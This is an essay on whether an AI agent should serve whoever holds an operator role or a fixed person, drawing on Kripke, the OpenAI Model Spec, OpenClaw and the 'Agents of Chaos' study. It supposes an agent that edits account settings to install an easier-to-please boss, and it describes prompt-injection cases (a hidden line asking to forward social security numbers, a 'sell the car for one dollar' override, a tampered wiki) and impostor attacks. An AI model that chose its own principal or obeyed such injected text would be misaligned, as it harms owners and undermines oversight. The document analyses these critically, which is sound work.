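# Whom an AI should serve: the holder of a role or a fixed person

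## Two ways of saying whom an AI should serve

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks on somebody's behalf, such as answering mail, writing and running code, booking flights or moving money. Its principal is the person or body it acts for and whose instructions it should follow. The term comes from economics, where a principal delegates a task to an agent, and Korinek and Balwit (2022) apply it to AI in *Aligned with Whom?*. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, often take the principal as given and study how to get the system to do what the principal wants. Who the principal is, and what makes them the principal, is a separate problem.

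A designer can specify whom an AI should serve by naming a position, so that the AI serves whoever holds it, or by naming a person, so that the AI serves only her. The choice makes no difference until someone else takes over her position.

Korinek and Balwit use "operator" for whoever creates, runs and controls an AI system, but they add in a note that different parties could do each of these things. It is therefore safer to speak of the operator role, which is the position of directing an AI. Different people can hold this role at different times, and whoever holds it at a given time is its occupant. A substitution is any change of occupant, whether by theft, force, appointment or the AI's own action.

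### Ana and Ben

Ana runs an agent that looks after her company's accounts. On Monday she gives it instructions, but on Friday the instructions come from Ben, who uses the same account with the same powers and tells the agent to move the company's reserve to a new bank. Ben may have stolen Ana's password. Ana may have changed jobs and signed the agent over to him, following the company's rules. Or the agent may have edited the account settings to put Ben in charge because he was easier to please than Ana.

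Friday's message can be identical in all these histories, yet most people will want to treat them differently. After the theft, the agent should go on serving Ana. After the appointment, it should serve Ben. If it installed Ben itself, it should still serve Ana, because an agent should not choose its own boss. Neither simple rule gives these results. Under "serve the operator", the agent serves Ben in every case, and under "serve Ana" it always serves Ana, even after she has legitimately handed over the job.

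In the factual sense, Ben occupies the role of operator because he directs the agent, however he came to do so. "Operator" could also reasonably mean "the person with the right to direct the AI", which would exclude a thief, but then someone has to specify what confers that right. This definition also helps less than one would hope against an agent clever enough to get Ben appointed through the proper procedure.

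### Names and descriptions

The difference between "Ana" and "the operator" is an example of a well-known distinction in the philosophy of language. In *Naming and Necessity*, the text of lectures from 1970, Saul Kripke called a term a rigid designator if it designates the same object in every possible world, and non-rigid if it does not. A possible world is a way things might have gone. Kripke insists that people stipulate possible worlds rather than discover them, so someone who says "suppose Nixon had lost" has already settled that the supposition is about Nixon.

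Kripke's example of a non-rigid term is "the President of the U.S. in 1970", which refers to a person by office. It designates Nixon, but it would have designated Humphrey if Humphrey had won the election. No one other than Nixon could have been Nixon, though Nixon might have had a different name.

Kripke argues that we can say of a particular man that he might have lost an election, however we describe him. Sceptics about the distinction held that it depends on the description, so that the man might have lost if described as Nixon but could not have lost if described as the winner. Kripke imagines one person pointing at Nixon and saying that he might have lost, and another objecting on these grounds. He says the second speaker is the one with a philosophical theory, while the first is talking about a man and anyone can understand him. Similarly, "What would Ana want if Ben had taken over?"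 is a sensible question, and nobody needs a list of Ana's qualities to know whom it is about.

Formal semantics can represent a term as a function from each possible situation to whatever the term refers to there. Kripke notes that this function is constant for a rigid term. Suppose there are four versions of Friday. In the first, nothing has happened; in the second, Ben has stolen the password; in the third, Ana has appointed him; and in the fourth, the agent has installed him. "Ana" refers to Ana in all four, while "the operator" refers to Ana in the first and Ben in the other three.

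Whether a term is rigid depends on how its present users understand it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rigid Designators*, it makes no difference what people in the imagined situation would use the word for. So Ben does not become Ana by logging in as "ana". But the string "ana" in a user database may not be a name in this sense. If the software accepts anyone who has the password as "ana", the string works like the description "whoever controls this account". The system's principal is then a role, even though its configuration file appears to name a person.

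### From situations to times

Ben's appointment actually happens, on a Wednesday, and the agent runs both before and after it. The contrast therefore has to cover times as well as possible situations, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy extends it this way. "The brightest non-lunar object in the evening sky" designates Venus today, but not on an evening when a passing comet outshines it. "Hesperus", an old name for Venus as the evening star, designates Venus at all times. Similarly, "the operator" can designate different people at different times, while "Ana" always designates the same person.

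A term can be rigid across times but not across situations. "The operator at noon on 1 March" refers to the same person whether someone uses the phrase in April or ten years later. But who that person is depends on what happened before noon. If Ben had stolen the password in February, the phrase would refer to Ben. This matters for an agent already running in February, because it may be able to affect who holds the role on 1 March.

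Serving one person over time also assumes that Ana this week and Ana ten years from now are the same individual. Some philosophers deny this of everyone, and take a person to be a series of momentary stages that resemble and succeed one another. The assumption raises difficulties even without that view. Kripke grants that identity over time can be vague for ordinary things. A table is still the same table after one chip is replaced, but seems to be a different one after too many are.

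Theorists also disagree about what a rigid term refers to in a situation where its object does not exist. Some say it refers to nothing there, and others say it still refers to the absent object. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy grants that the difference may not be substantive. But for an agent whose principal has died, it matters whether "what Ana wants" no longer applies or still means what she wanted, and the semantics of names will not settle that question.

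### Two readings of one sentence

The online essay *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* says an AI, A, is aligned with an operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." H looks like a name and "operator" looks like a job, so if "the operator" replaces H, the definition could refer to either whoever holds the job or one fixed person.

On the person reading, which philosophers call *de re* ("about the thing"), a particular individual, Ana, is in fact the operator, and the AI aims to do what she wants. On the role reading, called *de dicto* ("about what is said"), the AI's aim is that whoever is operator gets what that person wants. In logical notation the two readings have the same parts, but "there is someone who is the operator" stands outside "the AI aims" in the person reading and inside it in the role reading. Logicians call this a difference of scope.

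Ben's arrival changes what would satisfy the AI's goal under the role reading, but not under the person reading. The role reading also gives the AI a second way to meet the goal, because it can change the operator to suit the world as well as change the world to suit the operator.

This is different from a milder ambiguity about what the operator wants. An assistant who buys apples because he wrongly thinks Ana wants them gets her the wrong fruit, but he is still trying to do what Ana wants, not what Ben wants. *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* allows for such mistakes, describing an aligned AI as one that would try to work out the right thing to do but might fail.

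While Ana holds the role, an agent would act the same way under either reading, at least if it has no power over who holds the role. Developers who train such an agent with a single operator, and check that it does as she asks, therefore cannot tell from its obedience which goal it has learned. To find out from its behaviour, they would have to change the operator or give the agent a chance to do so.

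Kripke argues, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, that scope can't fully explain rigidity, because names keep the same reference even in the many sentences with no "might" or "must" for a description to stand outside. His argument is a reply to philosophers who explain names in general by scope, which would make "Ana" just "the operator" read the right way. For example, "Petrarch is never famous" is true of a world in which Petrarch dies in infancy. If "the famous humanist most closely associated with the Italian Renaissance" replaces the name, the sentence is true of no world. Standing orders to an agent often lack such words too. "The operator approves large payments" has no "wants" in it, and when the agent applies the order on Friday, the person who approves is Ben.

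### Fixing a reference once

So far this section has contrasted descriptions with rigid terms, but a description can also introduce a rigid term. Kripke's example is the metre. Suppose someone stipulates that one metre is the length of a certain stick, S, at a certain time. Kripke argues that this description fixes which length "one metre" refers to, but doesn't give the term's meaning. The term designates that length in every situation, including situations in which S has some other length. If somebody had heated S, for example, it would have been longer than a metre.

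An engineer can do the same with a principal. Suppose the set-up procedure for Ana's agent contains the line "the principal is whoever is operator at activation". If the line fixes a reference, the agent consults it once, finds Ana, and treats her as its principal from then on, like a program that saves the result of a query. If the line is the standing rule, the agent keeps the description and applies it again whenever it needs to identify its principal, like a program that saves the query and reruns it.

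The two versions ordinarily behave the same way. But if Ben shuts the agent down and activates it again, an agent with a fixed reference still serves Ana, while an agent with the standing rule now serves Ben. They also differ in how they reason about hypothetical cases. If asked to assess a history in which Ben had activated it in the first place, an agent with a fixed reference judges that history by Ana's wishes, and an agent with the standing rule judges it by Ben's.

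So a rigid principal does not require a proper name in the code. Kripke mentions an operator proposed by the philosopher David Kaplan, "Dthat", which turns any description into a term for the object that actually satisfies it. Rigidity cannot correct a mistake in the initial choice of principal. If Ben had already stolen the password when the agent was activated, the procedure would have picked out Ben, and the agent would have kept serving him instead of Ana.

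### Rigid designation is not the causal theory

In his lectures, Kripke also suggests how names come to refer, an idea people often confuse with rigidity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003) divides this causal theory into two parts. First, someone names an object, usually while perceiving it but sometimes by description, as when the astronomer Le Verrier stipulated that "Neptune" was to be whatever planet was disturbing the orbit of Uranus. Speakers then pass the name along in a chain, each borrowing its reference from the one before, so a later speaker can refer to the original object while knowing almost nothing about it. Kripke adds that whoever receives the name must intend to use it for the same thing, so a man who hears of Napoleon and gives the name to his pet aardvark has not joined the chain. Kripke offered this account as "a better picture" and declined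 to call it a theory.

The causal theory explains how a term gets its referent, while rigidity concerns whether that referent stays the same across situations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of each without the other. Suppose "Joy" names the most joy-filled individual there is, whoever that may be. Nobody picked out that individual by pointing, so no causal contact grounds the name, but it is rigid because it refers to the same individual even in situations where he is glum. Suppose instead that someone points at an old painting and uses "Originalowner" to designate, for any situation, the person who first owned that painting there. This term is causally grounded but not rigid, because its referent varies with the painting's history.

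In the AI version of the "Originalowner" case, an engineer puts a hand on a server and declares that the principal is whoever owns this machine. The engineer is physically touching the machine, but the principal still changes whenever the machine changes owners. This matters for proposals that look for the principal in an AI's causal history, such as Vanessa Kosoy's use of precursors, which are agents that could have prevented the AI from existing. Knowing that a criterion is causal isn't enough to tell whether it picks out the same person in every situation.

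A name's reference can also change as the name is passed along a causal chain. "Madagascar" once referred to a part of the African mainland. Marco Polo meant to use the name as others did, but he took it for the name of the island, which is what it now refers to. The philosopher Gareth Evans, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, imagines a nurse who accidentally switches two newly named babies, so that the man everyone comes to know as Jack is not the baby whose mother chose that name. Devitt (1998) writes in *Historical–causal theories* that the causal theory must explain how a name's reference can change when the dubbing is in the past and cannot. He answers that a name has many groundings in its bearer, with each new encounter adding one, so enough encounters with a new bearer can change the name's reference.

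Something similar could happen to an agent that keeps a file headed "Ana" if, for two years, every instruction in the file has come from Ben. On Devitt's view, "Ana" as the agent uses it has arguably come to refer to Ben. Rigidity doesn't prevent this, because it is a property of a term under a given interpretation, and here the interpretation has changed.

### Five rules

Designers of an AI need a finer distinction than role versus person. Role-based designation makes whoever holds the role the principal, while rigid designation keeps the same individual as principal. Each has two versions, and a fifth rule combines elements of both approaches.

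| Rule | Whose wishes count | Ben steals the password | Ana appoints Ben | The AI installs Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupant at each time | For what happens at any moment, those of whoever holds the role at that moment | Ben, from the theft on | Ben, from the appointment on | Ben, from the installation on, even while the AI is still planning it |
| Current occupant | For everything an action leads to, those of whoever holds the role when the AI decides | Ben, in decisions after the theft | Ben, in decisions after the appointment | Ana in the decision to install him, Ben in all later ones |
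| Fixed person | Ana's | Ana | Ana | Ana |
| Person at a fixed time (time-fixed designation) | Ana's, as they stood at a stated moment | Ana as she was then | Ana as she was then | Ana as she was then |
| Succession rule | Ana's until a valid handover, then her successor's | Ana | Ben | Ana, unless a valid handover covers the change |

Some notation helps distinguish the two role-based rules, which are easy to confuse. Let op(t) be the occupant at time t, and let v(x, t) measure how well things go at t by the wishes of person x. (That anyone could measure this is a large assumption, but it is harmless here.) An AI under the rule of the occupant at each time chooses the action with the highest total of v(op(t), t) over all future times. Under the current-occupant rule, an AI deciding at time d chooses the action with the highest total of v(op(d), t) over the same times. The AI's action can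 change whose wishes go into the sum under the first rule but not the second, because who holds the role at d is already settled when the AI compares its options.

The current-occupant rule is therefore rigid within a single decision and non-rigid from one decision to the next. For each decision, the agent identifies who holds the role and judges its options by that person's wishes. This makes the rule a more serious candidate than the phrase "serve whoever is in charge" suggests. On Monday the agent judges the plan to install Ben by Ana's wishes, so the rule gives it no reason to install him merely because he is easier to please. If Ben gets the role some other way, the agent works for him from its next decision.

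A time-fixed designation can use a date to select a person, as in "the operator at activation", or to select a version of a person's wishes, as in "Ana's wishes as they stood at activation". An engineer could do either without the other. An agent that serves whoever activated it, and follows that person's wishes as they change, is under the fixed-person rule.

Only the succession rule gives the verdicts most people would give about Ana and Ben. Those verdicts depend on which handovers count as valid, and the table does not explain what makes a handover valid. The rule can also have the same problem as serving the holder of a role. If an AI following it judged each future moment by the wishes of whoever would be the rightful successor at that moment, it would gain by arranging valid handovers to people who are easier to please. A succession rule must therefore also specify whose wishes govern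 the decision to bring in a successor.

### Designation, recognition and desert

All five rules specify whom the AI serves. How the AI recognises that person and whether it ought to serve them are two separate questions.

Kripke warns repeatedly against confusing what makes something the thing it is with the evidence people use to identify it. Authentication, which checks that a message comes from the person or account it appears to come from, uses passwords, keys and devices as evidence of who the principal is, but none of these makes anybody the principal. Suppose the agent obeys Ben after the theft. Under the fixed-person rule, it has mistaken Ben for its principal, Ana, and the remedy is a better login. Under the current-occupant rule, it has made no error, because Ben does occupy the role. A better login would only have made it harder for him to get there, so anyone who dislikes the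 result has to change the rule. The agent's behaviour is the same in both cases, so an incident report that records only the behaviour will not show which repair is needed.

Korinek and Balwit distinguish direct alignment, in which a system pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, from social alignment, in which it pursues goals consistent with those of society and takes into account everyone it affects. In their example, Mark builds a recommendation system to maximise engagement on a social network, finds that it sharply increases political polarisation, and carries on. The system correctly identifies whose goals to pursue and achieves them, but it harms people who are not its principals. Similarly, a rule may clearly designate Ana, and the agent may always recognise her, even though Ana is emptying the company's pension fund and Ben stole the password to stop her.

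## How deployed assistants and agents identify whom to obey

On Friday, Ben types "move the reserve to the new bank" into the page where Ana used to instruct her agent. Several programs process his instruction before any money moves. Each checks something, but in an ordinary set-up none checks that the person typing is Ana.

### From the keyboard to the bank

The first check is the login, where the service compares what Ben enters, usually a password and perhaps a code sent to a phone, with its record for the account "ana". A match shows only that somebody has Ana's credentials. A fingerprint reader comes closer to checking a person, but on most phones and laptops it only unlocks a key on the device, and it accepts any enrolled finger.

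The service then gives Ben's browser an access token, a string of characters that the browser attaches to each later request so that he doesn't have to log in again for every message. The service checks that the token is genuine, hasn't expired and covers this kind of request. Most such tokens work for whoever presents them, as a cinema ticket does. Ben could therefore get in without the password if he copied the token from Ana's laptop or used the laptop while she was at lunch.

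If a software firm built the agent on another company's model, the firm's program forwards Ben's words to the company that runs the model, along with a further credential, a key that identifies the firm as a paying customer. The key contains nothing about Ben or Ana.

The program also has to assemble the chat model's input, which is a list of messages, each labeled with its source. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, calls these labels roles. "System" marks messages that OpenAI adds, "developer" those from the maker of the application, and "user" those from the end user. "Assistant" marks the model's own earlier output, and "tool" marks the output of a program, such as a web browser, that the model has called. The application sets the label, and the model cannot change it. The application labels Ben's sentence "user", as it did Ana's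 on Monday.

The model becomes involved only at this point. It has to work out whether the text contains an instruction, whether a higher-ranking instruction forbids it, and whether it looks like a mistake or a trick. Unlike a server's token check, which is a calculation with a yes-or-no answer, a model's handling of its instructions is learned behaviour and can fail. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec.

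If the model complies, it writes a request to the bank's software, and the agent sends it with another token, which Ana approved months ago. The bank checks that token, treats the request as a valid one from Ana's agent, and moves the money.

The login by itself implements something close to the current-occupant rule, with control of the account as the role, but the procedures around it can follow a different rule. A bank that demands a passport before it resets a password is trying to keep the account tied to one person, as the fixed-person rule would. An employer whose administrator can reassign the account "ana" to Ben has a rough succession rule, though it is only as reliable as the administrator's judgement about who should get the account.

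### Labels mark positions

OpenAI uses the label "user" for what end users send, but also as a catch-all for other data meant for the model, so a message with this label may contain a spreadsheet that no user ever saw. Developers can send any sequence of developer, user and assistant messages, including "assistant" messages that the model never wrote. OpenAI adds that a model reached through a developer's application cannot determine whether there is an end user distinct from the developer or, if there is one, how its input and output relate to what that person types and sees.

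One person can fill two positions, as when a programmer tests her own application. OpenAI itself is sometimes the developer in ChatGPT. Many people can also share one position. If a company connects an agent to a team chat and the program labels every message "user", all the staff have the same label.

In Kripke's terms, "the user" in such a system is a non-rigid description, roughly "the person whose text the application has put in this slot". A developer can add a name, for example by inserting "the user is Ana" above the conversation, but the program will normally take that name from the account record. After the theft, it will insert the same line above Ben's messages, identifying Ben as Ana with the developer's authority.

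### Ranked authority

When messages with different labels conflict, a ranking of the labels decides which one the model follows. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI argued that many attacks succeed because models give a developer's instructions the same priority as text from strangers. They trained a model to follow lower-ranking instructions that were consistent with the higher-ranking ones, and to answer as if it had never seen the rest.

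OpenAI's first Model Spec, from the same year, had a similar order. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, summarised it as platform, developer, user, then tool, and remarked that it could hardly work any other way. By default, the model was to treat instructions inside quotations, attached files and tool outputs as information with no authority. In September 2025, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company renamed the platform level "root" and raised it above the system level, which had ranked equal with it. This made clear which rules nobody can override in a conversation.

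The latest version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes a reorganisation around five values, the first of which is "faithfulness to human intent". Whose intent the model should follow depends on the chain of command, OpenAI's ranking of itself, developers and users. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the new section on intent includes an updated version of this ranking. OpenAI sets the boundaries and trains the models to respect them, developers direct applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work subject to both. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found the two similar in philosophy and in practice.

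The October 2025 text sets out the levels as follows. The last column gives the rule that each comes closest to.

| Level | Source of the instructions | Who can fill the position | Closest rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The Model Spec's root sections | Nobody in a conversation | Person at a fixed time: OpenAI, when it wrote the version used in training |
| System | System sections and system messages | OpenAI | Fixed person, if a company counts as one |
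| Developer | Developer sections and developer messages | Any customer who builds on the model | Current occupant |
| User | User sections and user messages | Whoever's text the application labels "user" | Current occupant |
| Guideline | Defaults that context alone can override | Nobody in a conversation | Person at a fixed time, until a developer or user implies otherwise |
| No authority | Tool output, quoted text, the model's own earlier messages | Anyone | None |

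The entry for root rests on a clause in which OpenAI restricts a model to goals that follow from the chain of command and the specific version of the Model Spec it was trained on, "ignoring any previous, later, or alternative versions". If OpenAI revises the Model Spec, its existing models should keep following the old text until the company retrains them. This is time-fixed designation applied to a company's published wishes. A model should also disregard a purported future Model Spec that someone pastes into a conversation.

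The system level is tied to a fixed party only in the written rules, which say its instructions "can only be supplied by OpenAI". The model receives a message labeled "system" and cannot independently check who controls the servers that attached the label.

A model following the October 2025 text collects every candidate instruction, then drops those that conflict with a higher level, those that a later message at the same level has superseded, and those that look like mistakes. It follows the rest. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* illustrates the ranking with two requests. A hard rule prevents the model from helping a user make a bomb. The model can roast a user who asks for it, though, because the default against abuse ranks below the user's request.

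How an assistant treats later messages matters most for Ana and Ben. Suppose that on Monday Ana typed "never move the reserve without phoning me", and that on Friday Ben types, in the same conversation, "forget the phone call and move it". Both messages are at user level, so the assistant follows the later one. This is almost exactly the current-occupant rule. Ana could have protected herself by putting her order in the developer's instructions, which a user cannot override. But that protection depends on where she wrote the order, and Ben can delete it if he gets into the developer's settings.

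Requests for confirmation have the same weakness. When the source of an instruction is unclear, OpenAI wants the model to ask the user before doing anything with serious consequences. This is a good defence against text that a stranger has hidden in a web page, but not against Ben, because he is the one who will answer.

One passage in the October 2025 text is meant to tie authority to a particular person. For long tasks, the model and the user agree a "scope of autonomy", which covers what the model may do, what it may spend and when it must stop to ask. The model must keep to that scope unless "the original user or developer" approves a change. The word "original" fixes that person for the length of the task. The model can follow this rule only if it receives information about who the original user was and whether the person now typing is the same one. OpenAI suggests keeping the scope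 as a structured record with fields for permitted tools, latest time, maximum cost and limits on the tools, plus a space for free text. The list has no field for the person who agreed to the scope. The scope must also include a time limit, after which the model must stop until somebody confirms a new scope. This at least limits how long an old agreement can stay in force.

The October 2026 version may slightly strengthen the earlier occupant's position. Newsroom America reports that it adds a subsection on how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of what people want. On Friday, the account's memories are still of Ana. If she has never moved money without a phone call, a request to move it without one looks odd, and a cautious model might question it. But the model uses the memories only to interpret the user's request, and the user is now Ben, whose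 own activity will replace Ana's in the memories over time.

### An owner in a text file

OpenClaw is an open-source program for running a personal AI agent on one's own computer. It connects a model the owner chooses to messaging apps, stored memories and software tools. A hosted chatbot can identify its user by the login to its provider's site, but an OpenClaw agent may receive messages from many people through chat and email, so it needs a way to tell which of them it works for.

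An OpenClaw agent gets its information about its user from a folder of plain text files. According to OpenClaw's *Agent workspace*, USER.md records who the user is and how to address them. AGENTS.md holds the operating instructions, SOUL.md the persona and its limits, and IDENTITY.md the agent's name. OpenClaw also supplies a script for the first run, BOOTSTRAP.md, and deletes it afterwards. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes how this script guides the user through naming the agent, choosing its personality and recording basic facts about themselves. OpenClaw then puts the resulting files into the model's input on every turn.

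The first run records whoever is at the keyboard as the user, and the script that does this then disappears. This resembles Kripke's fixing of a reference. The fixed-person rule would describe the agent correctly if nobody could alter the record, but the agent rereads the file each time, and the file can change. OpenClaw provides a settings page for editing it. Shapira and colleagues note that the agent can also modify all of these files through conversation, including its own operating instructions.

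Editing USER.md can hand the agent over to someone else, so the arrangement is closest to a succession rule, but it has no test of which handovers are valid. When Ana changes jobs, she can put Ben's name in the file, and the agent will serve him from the next turn. Ben can make the same edit himself if he gets into the folder, and so can the agent. The file won't show who made the change. *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a page by Bau Lab, the laboratory behind *Agents of Chaos*, promotes the files as a way to give a model a lasting identity without hard-coding it. The agent's loyalty is also set in these files rather than hard-coded.

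The file also describes the user but doesn't give the agent a way to recognise them. If USER.md contains "Ana" and a message arrives from a chat account with the display name "Ana", the model has to decide whether the sender is the same person. Shapira and colleagues caution that a displayed identity does not prove authority, and impostors in their tests exploited this.

OpenClaw agents can also act when nobody has sent a message. By default, a "heartbeat" every thirty minutes prompts the agent to follow a checklist in another file, and scheduled jobs can start at set times. Nobody is in the user's position then, and the agent follows whatever the checklist contains, whether Ana wrote it last month or the agent added it this morning. Shapira and colleagues found both mechanisms buggy, and their agents rarely used them to pursue goals unprompted, instead asking a human for detailed instructions.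 The lack of a current user therefore matters less for now, though agents that run unattended for days would face this problem constantly.

### What "owner" means in *Agents of Chaos*

In their study of whether agents obey strangers, Shapira and colleagues define an agent's owner as the human operator who first configures it, has administrative control over the environment it runs in, and retains authority to change or revoke its permissions. Who first configured the agent is a historical fact that cannot change, whereas administrative control is a role that can pass from one person to another. The third condition is ambiguous because "authority" could mean either the power or the right to revoke permissions.

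Combining these requirements in one definition hardly matters in a two-week laboratory study, because the person who set up an agent will usually still be running it at the end. In a company, it matters within months. Suppose Ana configured the accounts agent and then signed it over to Ben, following the company's rules. Ana no longer has control, and Ben has control but didn't configure the agent first. Neither meets the definition, so the agent has no owner.

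Ben isn't a non-owner either. Shapira and colleagues define a non-owner as anyone who interacts with the agent without administrative authority, and Ben has that authority. Arguably, a Ben who stole the administrator's password would also be neither an owner nor a non-owner, at least if administrative authority means the power to run the machine. The definition therefore doesn't separate the lawful successor from the thief, the distinction people care about most.

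There are several ways to repair the definition. Without the condition about first configuration, the agent serves whoever has control, which is the current-occupant rule. Without the condition about control, the agent serves the person who set it up, which is the fixed-person rule. Keeping both conditions, but letting a proper transfer stand in for first configuration, gives a succession rule. The paper didn't require a choice among these rules, but anyone who builds a product on the same definition will have to make one.

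Besides the owner, the organisation that supplies the underlying model also influences an agent. Shapira and colleagues call this organisation the "provider". Its training shapes the agent's conduct before the agent has an owner, and editing USER.md does not change that influence. The agents in their study ran on models from two providers, Claude Opus from Anthropic and Kimi K2.5 from Moonshot AI.

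### Permission on loan

The bank in Ana's case must decide whether to give the agent access to her account, which is a separate question from whose instructions the agent follows. Ana could give the agent her bank password, but then it could do everything she can, and the bank could not tell its actions from hers.

Delegated authorisation avoids this. Under OAuth, the common standard, the agent's software sends Ana to the bank's own site, where she logs in and sees what access the agent has requested. If she approves, the bank issues a token that permits only that access, such as reading balances but not making payments. The agent never receives her password, and she can cancel the token without changing her password. Shapira and colleagues mention the example of an OpenClaw user granting an agent read-only access to a Google calendar.

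A 2020 extension of OAuth for exchanging one token for another distinguishes delegation from impersonation. Under impersonation, the agent's token makes it indistinguishable from Ana, while under delegation the token identifies both Ana and the agent acting for her. The difference matters most when someone later checks the bank's records to find out whether Ana or her agent made a payment.

Of the five rules, time-fixed designation is the closest to a delegated token, which records what Ana was willing to allow when she pressed the button. If she has since become more cautious but forgotten to cancel the token, the bank will still honour the old permission. Because she can cancel the token, it is somewhat closer to the fixed-person rule, and an expiry date limits the damage if she never thinks to cancel.

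The token, however, is tied to Ana's account. If Ana passes the agent to Ben and he logs in under his own name, the agent may go on using her permission at the bank. Ben is then directing a program that the bank believes is acting for Ana. To fix this, somebody has to cancel her token and get a new approval from whoever is now entitled to give it. If the company updates only USER.md, the file will name Ben as the agent's user while the token still ties the agent to Ana.

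### The confused deputy

A program that acts for two parties can misuse the authority of one on the instructions of the other, even when it has identified both correctly. *The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) named this problem and described a real incident. A compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run, had permission to write files in a system directory so that it could record statistics about its use. The same directory contained the billing records. Users could tell the compiler where to write debugging information, and one of them gave it the name of the billing file. The compiler overwrote the billing records with the debugging information.

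The user had no permission to access the billing file, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked only the compiler's permission. Stronger authentication would not have helped, since the system had already identified the user. The compiler had no way to specify that it was opening the file on the user's authority rather than its own. Hardy's remedy was for a party to hand over the permission together with the name of the file, so a user who may not write to a file would have no such permission to hand over.

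Like the compiler, AI agents often hold authority from one party while taking requests from another. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user pastes in an article about productivity and asks for a summary to email to colleagues. A line at the bottom of the article asks the reader to search the user's email for social security numbers and forward them to an outside address. The agent has the user's permission to search the mail, but the instruction comes from a stranger. OpenAI wants the model to write the summary, mention the odd request and ask whether the user meant it. In a second example, a car dealer's sales agent has the dealer's authority to make offers, and a customer orders it to ignore its instructions and sell a car for one dollar.

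Ranking helps with both. The dealer's instructions outrank the customer's, and text that the user merely quotes has no authority. But ranking determines which instruction prevails, while Hardy's problem concerns which permission a program may use to carry it out. Suppose Ben, still a junior clerk, asks the company's agent for the salary list. No higher-ranking instruction forbids it, and the agent can open the file because Ana, who runs payroll, once connected her account. If the agent gives Ben the list, it has followed the chain of command but shown him a file he could not have opened himself.

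A remedy like Hardy's would have the agent use Ben's permissions for Ben's requests and Ana's for Ana's. That is awkward for a language model, which takes in everyone's text together and produces a single stream of actions. The labels are in the model's input, while the access tokens are in the software around it, and in the set-ups described so far nothing connects each request to the bank with the message that prompted it.

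Designers also can't simply forbid agents to take instructions from documents, because a programmer who asks an agent to install software wants it to follow the installation guide. According to its release notes, OpenAI therefore clarified in October 2025 that a model may sometimes treat relevant tool outputs as having implicit authority, if this fits what the user wants and avoids unintended side effects. This is sensible, but it replaces a firm boundary with a judgement about intent. OpenAI gives the example of a user who tells the model to follow the security instructions on a company wiki after an intruder has altered the page. The user has delegated authority to the wiki, so the model has to notice that an IT department is unlikely to want two-factor login disabled.

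### Identity for agents

Standards bodies have started working on these problems. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publishes widely used security guidance, announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. According to Shapira and colleagues, its priorities include agent identity, authorization and security. A bank contacted by an agent, for example, would need to know which agent it is (identity) and what it may do and on whose behalf (authorization). A standard could settle how an agent proves both, but some other rule would still be needed to decide who the agent's principal is after Ana leaves.

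*How to Count AIs*, a proposal by the legal scholars Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, goes further towards naming a person. It imagines a householder in 2030 who lets an assistant speed up the home internet. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults several other companies' systems. Months later the FBI arrives, because the network has been borrowing a defence contractor's connection. One AI in the chain approved part of the plan, and nobody will claim that AI. The paper calls tying every AI action to some human principal "thin" identification, and compares it to the rules that make banks verify their customers. "Thick" identification is the harder task of telling the AIs themselves apart, so that the law can sanction the right one.

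Arbel and colleagues propose to solve both problems with the "A-corp", a new kind of company that AIs run and humans own. Each A-corp would have a secure digital certificate. Its human owner would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could pass limited permissions to other AIs. An act would legally count as the A-corp's only with the certificate, so every such act could be traced to identifiable owners. Those owners would be responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented.

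This is delegated authorisation through a legal person, and it has the same weakness, since a thief can present the certificate too. Thin identification also answers a slightly different question from Ana's. It finds the human who should answer for what an AI did, who need not be the human whose instructions the AI should follow. The AI manager of an A-corp is supposed to make most decisions itself, and one reason given for thick identity is that owners will often be unable to control the manager.

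Ownership, though, has an advantage over a password or an editable file as a way to identify a person. "The owner of this A-corp" is a role that different people could fill if owners could sell or bequeath an A-corp like an ordinary company. But a thief who takes the certificate does not become the owner, and neither does someone the AI manager prefers. Company law already has rules about who owns a business after a sale, a death or a fraud, so an A-corp would come with a succession rule, and the test of a valid handover would lie outside the agent's own files.

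## Impostors and hijacked accounts

A thief who takes an A-corp's certificate has proof of ownership without being the owner, and the same can happen with any agent. Someone can seem to be the operator because they have the right name or manner; hold the operator's credentials, such as the password, token or key that the software accepts; or be the rightful operator, the person entitled to direct the agent. Ana normally fits all three descriptions, so nobody notices which one the agent responds to.

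| Who is writing | Seems to be the operator | Has the credentials | Is the rightful operator | Obeying is a mistake if the principal is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, logged in as usual | Yes | Yes | Yes | (never a mistake) |
| Ben, from his own account, under the name "Ana" | Yes | No | No | Ana, the rightful operator, or whoever controls the account |
| Ben, with Ana's stolen password | Yes | Yes | No | Ana or the rightful operator |
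| Ana, from a new address after the theft | No | No | Yes | Whoever controls the account |
| Ben, appointed this morning, with no login yet | No | No | Yes | Ana or whoever controls the account |

An agent that believes a sender's false name makes a recognition error under all three rules, so a designer can fix the problem without choosing among them. But obeying Ben after he steals the password is an error only if the principal is Ana or the rightful operator. The last two rows show that an agent that rejects every sender it doubts will also reject people it should serve.

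### Six agents and twenty researchers

For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira and colleagues ran six OpenClaw agents in February 2026. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn used the model Kimi K2.5, while Doug and Mira used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine, stored memory and email, and its owner and other people could message it on Discord, a chat service. Twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents over two weeks, and the team encouraged them to try to break the systems.

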